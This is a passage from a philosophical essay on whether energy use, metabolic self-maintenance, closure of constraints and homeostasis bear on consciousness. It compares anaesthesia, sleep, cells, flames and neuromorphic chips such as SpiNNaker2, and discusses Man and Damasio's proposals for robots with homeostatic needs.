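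Kantonen and colleagues also compared responsive and unresponsive people who had received the same dose of the same drug. With every drug except S-ketamine, the unresponsive people had lower activity in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. Parts of the cortex were less active than in the placebo group whether or not people could respond. But the researchers scaled each scan to its own average, which would hide any difference in total energy use between responsive and unresponsive people.

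*Disruption of thalamic functional connectivity is a neural correlate of dexmedetomidine-induced unconsciousness* reports that when volunteers recovered from the drug, blood flow to the brain was still low, but coordination between the thalamus and certain areas of cortex had returned. Blood flow is only a rough guide to energy use, as S-ketamine shows, but this result also suggests that the pattern of brain activity matters more for awareness than the total amount.

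### Sleep and seizures

A PET study by Monte Buchsbaum and colleagues (1989) found that the brain uses about 23 per cent less glucose in sleep without rapid eye movements (non-REM sleep) than when awake. Other researchers have measured a fall of roughly 40 per cent in slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage. That leaves the brain's energy use at about 60 per cent of normal, compared with an average of 56 per cent for the minimally conscious patients. The brain of a person in dreamless sleep can therefore use as much energy as that of an injured person who is aware. In REM sleep, when dreams are vivid, the brain's energy use is close to its waking level.

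During a generalised convulsive seizure, a person is unconscious even though neurons across the brain fire together in intense bursts and use far more energy than usual. Shulman and colleagues mention sleep and seizures as reminders that high energy use is not enough for consciousness. High energy use could still enable awareness, but it is an unreliable marker because the total does not distinguish activity that supports awareness from activity that disrupts it.

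### Feeling in the membranes of cells

In his book *Transformer*, the biochemist Nick Lane suggests a much closer connection between energy and feeling. Bacteria, like mitochondria, pump protons across a membrane to make ATP. This leaves a voltage of roughly 150 millivolts across a layer about 5 nanometres thick, which is an electric field of about 30 million volts per metre. The voltage changes with the cell's food, oxygen and workload, so it reflects how well the cell is doing. Lane speculates that the fields these membranes produce could be the physical basis of feeling, in a very simple form even in bacteria.

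This proposal belongs to the third view, because the membrane voltage would be part of the feeling as well as a means of powering neurons. The proposal would also explain why a feeling should be about the organism's state. But even if the voltage tracks a cell's condition, that does not show that the cell feels anything, since a battery's voltage also tracks its charge.

Anaesthetics provide the most relevant evidence. Several inhaled anaesthetics interfere with complex I, the first enzyme in the mitochondrial electron transport chain. Some children with inherited defects in complex I need unusually little anaesthetic, and so do worms with a similar defect. Mice that lack a gene for one part of complex I stop responding to a tail pinch at less than half the usual dose of isoflurane.

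These findings link mitochondria to anaesthesia, but they don't establish that mitochondria contribute directly to feeling. Synapses need a lot of ATP to keep releasing transmitter, so a drug that slightly reduces the supply could silence synapses that a defect had already weakened. In mice, removing the gene from only certain excitatory neurons was enough to cause the sensitivity, which fits this explanation. The same defect makes mice resistant to ketamine, so it does not simply make consciousness easier to lose. A tail pinch also tests whether an animal moves, not whether it feels, and movement depends partly on the spinal cord.

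Other anaesthetics seem to act mainly on signalling. Propofol strengthens the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, and mice with one small change in a GABA receptor are much less sensitive to the drug. Lane could reply that such drugs also change mitochondrial voltages indirectly, by reducing the demand for ATP. He would then need evidence that the voltage change ends experience and that the signalling change alone would not.

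### Telling the three views apart

Cardiac arrest and low blood sugar are good evidence that energy enables awareness, because in both cases the loss of fuel comes first. Propofol is better evidence that energy use is a marker of awareness, since the drug acts on signalling and energy use falls as a result. The two views are compatible, and both are probably true.

Anyone who holds the third view has to specify which part of energy use is part of experience. It can't be the burning of glucose, because people who have fasted for weeks run largely on ketones and are still aware. It is also unlikely to be the amount of ATP in the brain, because animals still have most of their ATP ten seconds after blood flow stops, when a person would already have lost consciousness. Membrane voltages in mitochondria remain possible, since mitochondria stop passing electrons along within seconds of running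 out of oxygen.

Self-maintenance can also continue without awareness. Anaesthetised neurons still use some of the remaining glucose to make proteins and hold their resting voltage. This does not contradict Seth, who claims only that life is necessary for consciousness, but a metabolic view needs a further condition to explain why anaesthetised people are unaware.

A direct test would change how neurons get or use their energy while keeping every signal the same, then check whether experience changed. If experience changed, energy use would be more than an enabling condition or a marker. But people report their experiences using signals from the brain to the muscles, so identical signals would produce identical reports. Chalmers's silicon neurons raise the same difficulty. Experiments can still show that metabolism affects signalling and rule out particular versions of the third view, as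 fasting does for the version based on glucose.

A computer would show much the same correlation. A computer playing chess stops if it is unplugged, and while it is running, its power use reflects how hard it is working. The equations for glucose use in rats and for a spiking chip's power have the same form, a fixed amount plus an amount that grows with signalling.

The chip in the earlier example has 1 milliwatt of static power and uses 20 picojoules per event, so it draws 21 milliwatts at a billion events a second. If its chess program needs about 390 million events a second to keep up with the game, it will fail whenever the chip draws less than 8.8 milliwatts, 42 per cent of normal. An engineer could use that threshold to diagnose faults, but it would be no reason to think that chess partly consists of electricity. A functionalist would expect a conscious brain to have such a threshold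 too, so finding one does not favour a metabolic view.

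## The objection that organisms also live on outside energy

A computer stops when someone unplugs it, and a person loses consciousness when the heart stops, because in both cases energy no longer arrives from somewhere else. This causes trouble for a common contrast between machines and living things, in which a chip depends on the wall socket while an organism keeps itself going. Dennett's comparison of a chip to a communist economy, where the power supply provides for every transistor, draws on the same contrast. Someone who thinks that chips could be conscious might object as follows:

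1. Chips supposedly fail the metabolic test because their energy comes from outside.
2. The energy of organisms comes from outside too.
3. Therefore an outside supply cannot be what separates chips from organisms.

The philosopher of biology Nicholson (2018) considers a closely related objection in *Reconceptualizing the Organism*. An engine takes in fuel and gives off waste, so perhaps it "metabolises" its fuel as an animal metabolises food.

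### What the objection gets right

Every organism does live on outside energy. Ordered structures tend to run down, and an organism delays this only by taking in matter rich in usable energy and releasing heat and waste. According to Nicholson, the physiologist Max Rubner showed at the end of the nineteenth century that an animal of steady weight gives off as much energy as it takes in. At steady weight, an adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day therefore gives off about 8.4 million joules, an average of 97 watts. A chip on mains power likewise turns nearly all the energy it draws into heat.

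Organisms depend on their surroundings more than machines do. A chip can lie in a drawer for years, exchanging almost nothing with the room, and still work, whereas an active animal must constantly exchange matter and energy to maintain itself. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who faults chips merely for needing outside energy.

### Four questions about a supply

The best reply is to ask more exactly what differs. "Living on outside energy" covers at least four questions:

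- Where does the energy come from?
- Who or what controls how much of it the system takes in?
- What does the system use it for?
- What happens to the system's structure if the supply stops?

The energy comes from outside in both cases, so any difference must lie in control, use or the effects of a shortage.

Even bacteria have some control over what they take in, because their pattern of straight swims and tumbles tends to carry them towards food. Quanta Magazine's *What Physical Life Force Turns Biology's Wheels* (2026) describes how the biophysicist Howard Berg recorded this pattern with a microscope that tracked one swimming bacterium. A chip draws more current when its workload rises, but it does not move towards a power source. However, Grey Walter's robots did return to their charger, so a machine can have this kind of control without maintaining its own body.

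The two differ more clearly in how they use the energy. Nicholson replies to the engine comparison that one can always tell an engine's frame from the fuel passing through it. The fuel never becomes part of the frame, whereas an animal's food becomes its body. He concludes that "In organisms everything flows". This is a slight exaggeration, since tooth enamel and the proteins at the centre of the eye's lens last a lifetime, but it is true of nearly all the parts that do a cell's work.

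### Needful freedom

Jonas called this situation "needful freedom". *Hans Jonas' Philosophy of the Organism* quotes a letter he wrote to his wife as a soldier during the Second World War, in which he proposed freedom as the guiding concept for interpreting life. He meant that an organism's form is not tied to any particular matter. A stone is the same stone because it consists of the same stuff, but a woman of fifty is still the person she was at twenty although most of her atoms have changed. The freedom is "needful" because she keeps it only by continually finding new matter.

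On this view, the need for an outside supply counts in favour of organisms. Jonas would fault a chip for depending on mains power too little, not for depending on it at all, since the chip itself survives a power cut.

Marcos (2023), in *The Concept of Organism in the Philosophy of Hans Jonas*, criticises the use of the word "freedom" for organisms. The word does suggest more than Jonas's description supports. Like an organism, a standing wave behind a rock in a river keeps its form while the water in it changes, and it vanishes if the water stops. But unlike an organism, which builds and repairs its own body, the wave does not make or repair the rock that shapes it.

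### Work that builds its own channels

The biologist Stuart Kauffman made that difference central. He adopted the chemist Peter Atkins's idea that work is a constrained release of energy. Gunpowder burned on open ground only makes heat and smoke, but in a cannon the barrel forces the hot gas to push a ball. Making the barrel took work, and firing the cannon makes no new barrels. In a cell, by contrast, some of the work builds the structures that will constrain the next release of energy. Kauffman calls this a cycle of work and constraints.

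In Edge's *The Adjacent Possible*, Kauffman defines an autonomous agent as something that can reproduce itself and carry out at least one thermodynamic work cycle. Reproduction seems out of place as a requirement for consciousness. A mule is usually sterile, but it repairs itself and is as good a candidate for consciousness as a horse.

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, turn the idea into definitions. Something is a constraint on a process, over a given stretch of time, if it meets two conditions:

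- The process goes differently under its influence than it would otherwise.
- The features that make this difference are the same after the process as before.

An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up, because the reaction leaves it unchanged. Enzymes break down over days, though, and the cell's ribosomes, which assemble proteins, have to make new ones. One constraint depends on a second if the second constrains a process that produces features the first needs to work. The dependence is direct if that process produces the finished features without any later steps.

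A set of constraints has closure if every member depends directly on another member, every member helps to produce another, and the set cannot be divided into two separately closed sets. Such a set can still be completely open to energy and matter, which flow in from outside and out again while the constraints that channel them produce one another.

### A cell and a chip

Consider a bacterium that engineers have modified to make human insulin, living in a heated vat. In the diagram, an arrow means "constrains a process that produces or maintains":

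```
heated vat --> ribosomes --> lipid-making enzymes --> membrane
                ^    |                                   |
                |    +--> insulin                        |
                +----------------------------------------+
```

The ribosomes make the enzymes, the enzymes make the fats for the membrane, and the membrane holds in the parts that form new ribosomes. These three form a closed loop. The vat and the insulin are outside it, because the bacterium needs the vat's warmth but does nothing to maintain the vat, and it makes the insulin but gets nothing from it.

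A neuromorphic chip that adjusts its connections as it runs, as Loihi can, looks like this:

```
factory --> learning circuits --> stored weights
   |                                   ^
   +-----> voltage regulator ----------+
```

The weights affect which spikes follow which, but they don't help produce or repair the circuits or the regulator. The factory makes these parts, and none of them contributes to the factory.

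The chip does contain one kind of loop on a smaller scale. Many chips store a bit in a pair of inverters, small circuits whose output is low when their input is high. Each inverter's output is the other's input, so a high voltage on one side keeps the other side low, which keeps the first side high. Charge leaks away constantly, and each voltage directs the current that restores the other. The two voltages arguably meet Montévil and Mossio's definition, and a chip has millions of such pairs. But the voltages restore only each other, and the pair cannot repair a transistor that burns out.

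The loop in the bacterium also takes time to appear. Over a thousandth of a second, a cell and a chip look much alike, because neither an ion channel nor a transistor changes noticeably while charge moves through it. Montévil and Mossio say that a description of closure in an adult mammal must cover timescales from a fraction of a second to a substantial part of its lifespan. This brings back the problem of the silicon neuron that cannot repair itself, since a stab of pain can end long before the loop is complete. Perhaps it is enough that some repair is always under way, but this needs an argument.

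### Life support, pregnancy and symbiosis

Some living things seem to have as little control over their supply as a chip does. All the systems in this table take their energy from outside:

| System | What controls uptake | What the energy maintains | If the supply stops for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip on mains power | Its own activity, within a supply that people provide | Voltages and stored bits | It stops, but its structure remains |
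| Patient on a drip and ventilator | Hospital staff, and the patient's cells | The patient's tissues | The patient dies |
| Foetus | The mother's body and the placenta | Its own growing tissues | It dies |
| *Carsonella*, a bacterium inside insects | Largely the insect | Its own proteins, but not its membrane | It dies |
| Bacterium on an electrode | The experimenter, and proteins in the cell | The whole cell | It dies |
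| Candle flame | Its own heat | The heat that keeps it burning | It goes out |

Other people control almost everything that reaches a patient on intravenous feeding and a ventilator. A pump sends glucose, amino acids, fats and salts into a vein at a rate the doctors choose, and a machine pushes air into the lungs. From outside, the patient's situation looks similar to that of a vat of chemicals described by Bickhard (2016) in *Inter- and En- activism*, which pumps and reservoirs keep from settling into equilibrium. But the patient's cells still make ATP and use it to rebuild themselves, which the contents of the vat need not do. Some paralysed people live on ventilators for years, fully awake, and answer questions by moving their eyes, so consciousness cannot require the body to control its own uptake.

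The case also raises the question of which loop matters. Montévil and Mossio treat cells and bodies as separate, nested levels of closure. A ventilator takes over the work of the breathing muscles, which belong to the body's loop, but leaves the loops inside the cells intact. Suppose machines also replaced the heart, kidneys and digestive system, until they supported little more than a living brain. Godfrey-Smith's argument would still apply, because it concerns what happens in and between neurons. Seth's would be harder to apply, because his account of feeling starts from the brain's regulation of a body. He could appeal instead to each neuron's maintenance of itself, but the connection with emotion would then be much weaker.

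A foetus gets its oxygen and nutrients from its mother's blood, through a placenta that grows largely from the embryo's own cells. It uses them to build itself, so it is no harder for the reply to explain than the patient is. The early embryo is a more interesting case because it relies at first on ribosomes and other machinery that its mother put into the egg. Its own genes largely take over only after several cell divisions. An embryo therefore begins with parts that something else made, as a chip does. This is true of every organism, so it cannot count against chips. But unlike a chip, the embryo goes on to take over its own upkeep.

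The bacterium *Carsonella* lives inside special cells of sap-sucking insects and, as Godfrey-Smith notes, has only 182 genes. None of them are for making membranes or controlling cell division, and he thinks it is probably better to regard *Carsonella* as an organelle, a specialised part of the insect's cell. The insect also depends on the bacterium, which makes some of the amino acids missing from the insect's diet. Montévil and Mossio would ascribe closure primarily to the whole that includes both partners. They also suggest distinguishing the partners by counting the dependencies within a small region of one cell as that region is enlarged. The count rises quickly within a cell, levels off at its edge and rises again inside the next. In *Carsonella* it would presumably level off early.

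If some sap-sucking insects are conscious, then a conscious animal's loop can run through another organism. That makes it harder to say why a chip's loop could not run through a factory, since chips control the machines that make chips. Montévil and Mossio address a similar problem with the example of a group in which some people hunt and others cook. The hunters and cooks keep one another alive, but only through many later steps such as eating and digestion, so they argue that the dependence is too indirect for the group to count as one closed system. A chip that controls a factory machine may affect the next chip more directly, but the new chip does nothing for the old one or for itself. At best, the semiconductor industry and the people who run it would together have closure, but the question is whether an individual chip is conscious.

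The heart pacemaker that Boden discussed is outside the person's loop, as the vat is outside the bacterium's. *Carsonella* is inside the insect's loop because it and the insect each supply something the other needs.

### Bacteria on an electrode

Some bacteria that normally take electrons from dissolved iron can take them from an electrode instead. Proteins in the cell's outer layers carry the electrons inside. Most of the electrons pass to oxygen, releasing energy that the cell uses to make ATP. The cell also uses energy to push other electrons the opposite way, to turn carbon dioxide into the materials of its body.

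An experimenter could run such a bacterium and a neuromorphic chip from the same laboratory supply. Both would receive electrons at a voltage the experimenter chose, and neither could do anything if the experimenter turned the supply off. This makes the bacterium the clearest support for the objection, since its energy has the same source and form as the chip's. But unlike the chip, which takes in only current, the bacterium also takes in carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus, and uses the current to build them into new enzymes and membranes.

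### The candle flame

A candle flame is another test of the reply. Bickhard divides stable things into two kinds. Some, like atoms, stay as they are when left alone and break up only when energy is added. Others, like flames, last only while something maintains the conditions for them, and disappear if they are cut off from their surroundings. Bickhard calls the flame self-maintaining because it maintains many of these conditions itself. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax and keeps the temperature high enough for burning, while the rising hot gas draws in fresh air and carries the waste away.

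A flame is also precarious. J. B. S. Haldane, whom Nicholson quotes, compared a flame to an animal because nobody can stop either one, examine its parts and start it again. On these points a flame is closer to an organism than any neuromorphic chip is, yet nobody thinks it is conscious. *Living systems* notes that people do not even describe a flame as consuming wax in order to preserve itself.

Most metabolic views can accept this, because they treat self-maintenance as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. The flame is a bigger problem for Jonas's inference from having to keep going to having a stake in what happens. A flame also has to keep going to exist. If it has no stake in anything, a bacterium's stake must come from something the flame lacks.

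Bickhard suggests that the flame has no alternative action when the wax runs out. A bacterium can stop swimming in a bad direction and tumble instead, which lets it keep maintaining itself as conditions change, so he calls it recursively self-maintaining. He places basic awareness at a higher level, in agents that have to select among possible actions. But household equipment can come close to what the bacterium does. In many older gas heaters, the pilot flame warms a sensor that generates a small current, which holds the gas valve open. The flame controls its own fuel supply, and an engineer could add a valve that switched to a second tank when the first ran low.

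Closure gives a better reason to separate them, since the flame makes neither the valve nor the sensor. Without such equipment, a flame may have no closure of constraints at all. Montévil and Mossio say the water cycle has none, because clouds, rain and rivers turn into one another without constraining one another, and the ground and the sun shape the cycle from outside. A flame seems similar, although Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological*, say it is still debated whether self-organising systems of this general class have a simpler form of self-determination.

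Nicholson adds that organisms also differ in storing energy, which lets them survive gaps in the supply, and in having membranes and specialised parts. He doubts that these differences are unbridgeable, because life must at some point have developed from simpler self-organising processes.

In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, Deacon and García-Valdecasas look for a difference in kind. A self-organising process tends to destroy the conditions it needs, as a flame does when it burns through its wax. They describe how two such processes can be linked so that each keeps the other from running itself out. Deacon has imagined a set of molecules that speed up one another's production and also produce pieces of a shell as a by-product. The shell closes around the molecules and stops the reaction before it has used everything up. If the shell breaks near fresh material, the reaction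 starts again and makes a new one. Nothing in a candle restrains the burning in this way, so this restraint distinguishes cells from flames without mentioning machines. A system with such a shell is still far from anything that feels.

### Whether the criterion is principled

The repaired criterion combines self-maintenance with precariousness. A critic could fairly suspect that someone first decided that chips are not conscious and then looked for a property chips lack.

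The history of closure does not support this suspicion. Montévil and Mossio trace the idea to Kant's 1790 account of living things, and they offer it as a theory of biological organisation, not of consciousness. They mention computers only in a footnote, where they note that a computer's components do not disintegrate when someone takes the machine apart. They also leave open whether some non-biological systems might have closure. Mossio and Bich think this is highly unlikely, but that is a prediction about what exists, and a single machine that rebuilt itself would refute it.

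The criterion also treats like cases alike. It excludes the stored bit, the pilot flame, the pacemaker and the chip because none of them rebuilds the parts that handle its energy. Boden's strongest sense of metabolism already required such rebuilding in the 1990s. The criterion includes the patient, the foetus and the electrode-fed bacterium despite their outside supplies. *Carsonella* is a borderline case, but biologists already disagree about whether it is an organism.

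*On the naturalisation of teleology* (2021) raises two difficulties unrelated to machines. Autocatalysis, in which the products of a chemical reaction speed up the reaction itself, seems to meet the defining features of autopoiesis without having any purpose. Closure also does not identify who ultimately benefits from a system's activity. A cell and the body it belongs to both have closure, and Mossio and Bich concede that an ecosystem might too. Consciousness always belongs to some subject, and closure alone does not establish whether that subject is the cell, the animal or the ecosystem.

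The charge of tailoring is stronger against the step from life to experience. Every creature known to be conscious contains liquid water, and chips do not, but nobody treats this alone as a reason to deny that chips could be conscious. Closure is a far more interesting property than containing water, but its defenders still need to explain what it contributes to experience. De Weerd finds that biological naturalists have given little attention to what such an explanation should involve. He also notes that properties such as metabolism and autopoiesis do not obviously require a system to be alive, so someone could hold that consciousness needs them without believing that only living things are conscious.

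Asking defenders of the criterion about a machine that met it can show whether they are applying a principle or protecting a conclusion. Anyone who would still reject the machine must have another reason for excluding machines. Godfrey-Smith allows that living activity might be possible in an artificial system, though he expects anyone who achieved it to have taken a different path from familiar AI and robotics.

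## Throttling, battery management and power gating as homeostasis

Machines that cannot rebuild their parts can still protect them. A laptop slows its processor when the chip gets too hot, and a phone shuts down before its battery is completely flat. These controls look like homeostasis, and neuromorphic chips use them too, so the chips may already have part of what metabolic views require.

### Ashby's essential variables

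The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described homeostasis in a way that applies to machines as well as animals. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he represents a living mouse as a set of possible states. The mouse survives an encounter with a cat if its new state is still in the set. Survival is therefore a kind of stability. Ashby defined the limits of the set by "essential variables", such as body temperature, which have to stay within a certain range for the animal to live. He counts the brain, along with claws and shells, as "a means to survival".

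In 1948 Ashby completed the homeostat, a machine he built from four Royal Air Force bomb control units. Each unit had a magnet that could swing away from its central position, and each magnet's swing affected the other three. If a magnet swung too far, a switch changed that unit's settings to another of 25 random combinations, and kept changing them until the magnets settled. The four units together gave the machine 25⁴ = 390,625 arrangements to search. It could therefore become stable again even after Ashby reversed one of its connections.

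Ashby's homeostat showed how an animal might regulate the variables its life depends on. The machine regulated the position of its magnets, but a magnet stuck at the end of its range did it no harm, so the position was an essential variable only because Ashby treated it as one.

### Thermal throttling

A sensor on the chip measures the processor's temperature, often with a diode whose voltage falls by about 2 millivolts per degree of warming. When the temperature reaches a limit, typically around 100°C, a controller lowers the clock frequency and supply voltage to prevent overheating. If the chip still gets hotter, another circuit cuts the power.

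Lowering both works well because of the formula for switching power:

P = α × C × V² × f

C is the chip's total capacitance, α is the fraction of it that charges in an average clock cycle, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. Take a chip with an activity α of 0.1 and a capacitance of 100 billionths of a farad, running at 1 volt and a billion cycles a second:

0.1 × (100 × 10⁻⁹) × 1² × 10⁹ = 10 watts

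Reducing the frequency by 20 per cent would cut the power from 10 watts to 8 watts. Transistors can switch more slowly at the lower frequency, so the controller can reduce the voltage too. If the voltage also falls by 20 per cent, the power becomes 10 × 0.8² × 0.8 = 5.1 watts. The same job takes 25 per cent longer but uses 36 per cent less switching energy.

Overheating can damage a chip. Heat increases leakage current, which produces more heat. It also makes the chip's metal wires wear out sooner. But many phones throttle well before their processors are in danger, to keep the case from becoming too hot to hold.

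### Cores that follow the spikes

Neuromorphic engineers also lower voltage and frequency to save energy when a network is less active. Höppner, Vogginger and colleagues tested this on a four-core prototype of SpiNNaker2 in *Dynamic Power Management for Neuromorphic Many-Core Systems* (2019). They took the idea partly from the brain, which sends more energy to the regions that need it.

At the start of each millisecond, software on each core counts the spikes waiting in a queue and sets the core's voltage and frequency to match. In one test network, the settings were:

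| Spikes waiting | Voltage | Clock frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 0.70 volts | 125 megahertz |
| 20 to 99 | 0.85 volts | 333 megahertz |
| 100 or more | 1.00 volts | 500 megahertz |

Going from the highest setting to the lowest reduced the energy per task by 50 per cent and the power by 85 per cent. The formula predicts almost the same reductions, 51 per cent for energy (0.7² is 0.49) and 88 per cent for power (a quarter of 0.49 is about 0.12).

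The test network passed bursts of spikes from one group of neurons to the next, so each core was busy only briefly. Switching between settings, rather than staying at the highest, cut the cores' power by 74 per cent, from 87.4 to 23.0 milliwatts. Total power fell by only 47 per cent, from 135.6 to 71.2 milliwatts, because the router, timer and memory interface drew 48.2 milliwatts either way. On another prototype with a narrower voltage range, the same method saved 60.4 per cent, according to *The SpiNNaker 2 Processing Element Architecture for Hybrid Digital Neuromorphic Computing* (2021).

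*The SpiNNaker2 chip* reports results from the finished chip, which recognised hand gestures in one-second recordings. With automatic switching it used 0.741 joules, 28 per cent less than the 1.023 joules it used at the high setting. Keeping every core at the low setting lowered average power to 0.67 watts but used 2.010 joules, because the chip then needed three seconds instead of one. Accuracy was the same in all three cases.

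SpiNNaker2 supplies more power to a core when its activity rises, regardless of how much energy is left in a battery. K-ATP channels in neurons work in the opposite direction, reducing a neuron's activity when its energy runs short. SpiNNaker2's control is more like the brain's local blood flow, which increases where neurons are active. The control's purpose is to help each core meet a deadline. A core that took too long would be unharmed, but its simulated neurons would fall out of step with the others.

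### Battery management

A battery-management circuit estimates how much charge is left by adding up the current that flows in and out. If a full battery of 3 ampere-hours supplies half an ampere for two hours, 2 ampere-hours remain. Small errors in measuring the current accumulate. If the sensor reads 5 milliamperes too low, the estimate will be off by 0.12 ampere-hours after a day, or 4 per cent of the battery's capacity. The circuit therefore periodically corrects its estimate using the battery's voltage at rest.

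The circuit also stops charging a typical lithium-ion cell at about 4.2 volts, because overcharging can deposit metallic lithium inside the cell and start a fire. It disconnects the load when the cell's voltage falls to a cut-off between 2.5 and 3 volts, because deeper discharge can dissolve copper inside the cell and later cause a short circuit.

Larger batteries also need cell balancing. When cells are connected in series, the same current passes through all of them. If one starts out 10 percentage points fuller than the rest, it will be full when they are at 90 per cent, and charging has to stop. To prevent this, a balancing circuit drains the fuller cell through a resistor until the cells match.

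Battery management is the best example of homeostasis among the three kinds of control. A neglected battery cell can permanently lose its capacity, and the circuit that protects it usually runs on the charge it regulates. But the cell is only one part of the device, and if it fails, someone can replace it and the chip will work as before.

### Power gating

Lowering the voltage reduces leakage but does not stop it. In power gating, a large transistor disconnects an idle block of the chip from its supply. The 152 cores of SpiNNaker2 draw 214.7 milliwatts when asleep at 0.5 volts and 59.7 milliwatts when gated off.

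A disconnected block loses whatever its ordinary memory held, and restarting it takes energy. If a block leaks 1 milliwatt and takes 10 microjoules to restart, gating saves energy only when the block stays off for more than

10 microjoules ÷ 1 milliwatt = 10 milliseconds.

Power gating by itself only responds to idleness and doesn't keep any variable within limits, so it isn't homeostasis. A controller could make it part of a homeostatic loop by gating off blocks to keep a chip cool. The body does something similar in cold weather when it restricts blood flow to the fingers, which helps keep the internal organs warm. But unlike a gated core, which can stay off for a year and then work normally, fingers get frostbite if they stay cold for too long.

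### Comparing them with the body

The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, regulates body temperature by triggering sweating or shivering. Above about 42°C, cells throughout the body begin to fail, including those of the hypothalamus.

Beta cells in the pancreas help regulate blood glucose, which they measure by burning it. When glucose rises, they make more ATP, which closes K-ATP channels much like those in neurons. This changes the cell's voltage and makes it release insulin, which causes muscle and fat to take up glucose. The beta cell's own metabolism is therefore part of the sensor. A chip's temperature sensor heats up with the chip, but it doesn't use that heat as its energy source.

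Four tests help to compare these systems with the chip's controls:

| What is regulated | Does it matter to the system's survival? | What set the limit? | Does the regulator depend on it? | Does regulation affect other processing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body temperature | Yes | Evolution | Yes | Yes, through thirst, tiredness and the search for shade |
| Blood glucose | Yes | Evolution | Yes | Yes, through hunger and attention |
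| Chip temperature | Yes, at the extremes | Engineers | Yes, since heat can damage it too | Usually only its speed |
| Battery charge | Yes for the battery, rarely for the chip | Engineers | Usually | Through slowing, warnings and the cut-off |
| Idle blocks (power gating) | No | Engineers | No | Only by turning blocks off |

The test about who set the limit seems the least important, since neither an animal nor a chip chooses its safe temperature. Both limits also depend on materials, because proteins and metal wires fail at certain temperatures. The main difference is that engineers can set a limit for a person's benefit rather than the chip's, as when a phone slows down to protect its owner's hand.

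Some people with type 1 diabetes wear an insulin pump that adjusts its output according to a glucose sensor. The manufacturer and the patient's doctor choose the target range, and the pump runs on a battery, not on glucose. This loop fails two of the tests, but the patient is still conscious, as is a paralysed person on a ventilator.

Chips probably differ most clearly from animals in how regulation affects other processing. A hungry person notices food more readily and may take more risks to get it, whereas a throttled laptop takes longer to do a sum but gives the same answer. Throttling could affect a spiking network more deeply. At SpiNNaker2's low setting, many cores needed nearly 2 milliseconds to finish a step of the gesture task. If overheating forced them to that setting while the network ran in steps of 1 millisecond, some neurons would fall behind and the pattern of spikes would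 change. The slower clock would help cool the chip, but the altered spikes would not help regulate its temperature.

### Robots that return to the charger

A robot can use its signals to meet its energy needs. Grey Walter's two robots, which he called tortoises, each had a light sensor, a touch sensor, two motors and two vacuum tubes in place of neurons. With a charged battery, a tortoise approached dim lights and turned away from bright ones. As the battery ran down, its circuit became less sensitive, so the bright lamp in its hutch no longer drove it away, and it could roll inside and connect to the charger. Once recharged, it was repelled by the lamp again and left.

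The state of the tortoise's battery directly changed how its circuit responded to light, so the tortoise needed no stored number to represent its charge. The program in a modern robot vacuum cleaner does store an estimate of the charge, and it sends the robot back to the dock when that estimate falls to, say, 15 per cent.

A number meant to represent a need can fail to do so in two ways. It may not track any physical quantity, as with the energy levels of Boden's simulated animals, or it may track a real quantity that does the system little harm when it runs out. The vacuum cleaner's estimate tracks real charge, but a robot that runs flat usually just has to be carried to its dock, whereas an animal that runs out of energy dies.

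Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, proposed giving robots needs of the second, more serious kind. They observed that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves open whose goals they are, and argued that an intelligent agent should have its own goal of preserving itself. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they expected that a robot able to sense threats to its existence would have to develop feelings to guide its behaviour. The flexible materials used in soft robotics would help its body sense such threats.

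The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio repeated the idea in the Science News interview *‘Feeling & Knowing’ explores the origin and evolution of consciousness*. He said that a conscious robot would need some vulnerability, and that a computer able to sense departures from its proper state would be "on the way to creating feelings". A laptop that throttles already senses such departures, so this second condition is too weak unless vulnerability is the main requirement. Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body* suggests that vulnerability might involve more than being destructible. People can destroy a robot with an axe, but a living body also grows, ages and declines without anyone attacking it.

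### When the need is a learning rate

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried to build vulnerability into a neural network. They criticised earlier systems for regulating "certain arbitrary values" that their designers had merely labelled homeostatic. In their own network, the regulated value was the learning rate, which determines how much each example changes the network's connections. A rate that is too low makes the network adapt slowly, and one that is too high makes learning unstable.

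The network classified handwritten digits. Digits from 0 to 4 were supposed to lower its learning rate, and those from 5 to 9 to raise it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the program used the network's guess about the current digit to predict the effect on the learning rate. It then tested two copies of the network on recent images, one with the changed rate and one with the existing rate. If the changed rate gave better accuracy, the network "ingested" the digit and adopted that rate. Otherwise it rejected the digit.

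The researchers then made the task unstable by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that images of 0 might suddenly count as 9. With no swaps, a network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the self-regulating one. With a swap every 100 images, the fixed-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. When periods of rapid and slow change alternated, the self-regulating network raised its learning rate quickly but lowered it slowly.

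The experiment shows that adjusting the learning rate can help when the task keeps changing, but it is weak evidence that vulnerability helps. In Man and colleagues' published algorithm, the program changes the learning rate according to the digit the network predicts, not the actual digit. If the network mistakes a 3 for an 8, the program tests a higher learning rate and adopts it if it works better, but never applies the effect the 3 should have had. The researchers compared this method with fixed and randomly changing learning rates, but not with a program that tried higher and lower rates without using digits to choose them, which might do just as well.

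The learning rate is less arbitrary than a simulated animal's energy level because it affects how well the network can go on learning. But it is unrelated to the energy or hardware that keeps the network running. A network with a very bad learning rate classifies digits poorly, but it still runs as long as the computer is on.

### Whether real homeostasis would be enough

A robot that regulated its own charge, temperature and structural damage would have much more at stake than this network. Seth accepts that such a robot could have real homeostasis without being autopoietic, and that it could also have allostasis. Allostasis keeps a system stable by changing it in advance or as conditions demand. For example, blood pressure rises briefly when a person stands up, which stops them from fainting. A robot that charged fully before a long trip would be doing something similar.

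A functionalist could use Seth's account of emotion to argue that the robot needs nothing more:

1. Experiences feel good or bad because of the part they play in predicting and regulating the state of a body.
2. A robot could have internal states that play this part for its own charge, temperature and damage.
3. Therefore a robot could have experiences that feel good or bad.

According to this argument, self-production explains how animals came to have bodies worth regulating, but it isn't part of what makes regulation feel like something. A robot's maker could supply the body instead.

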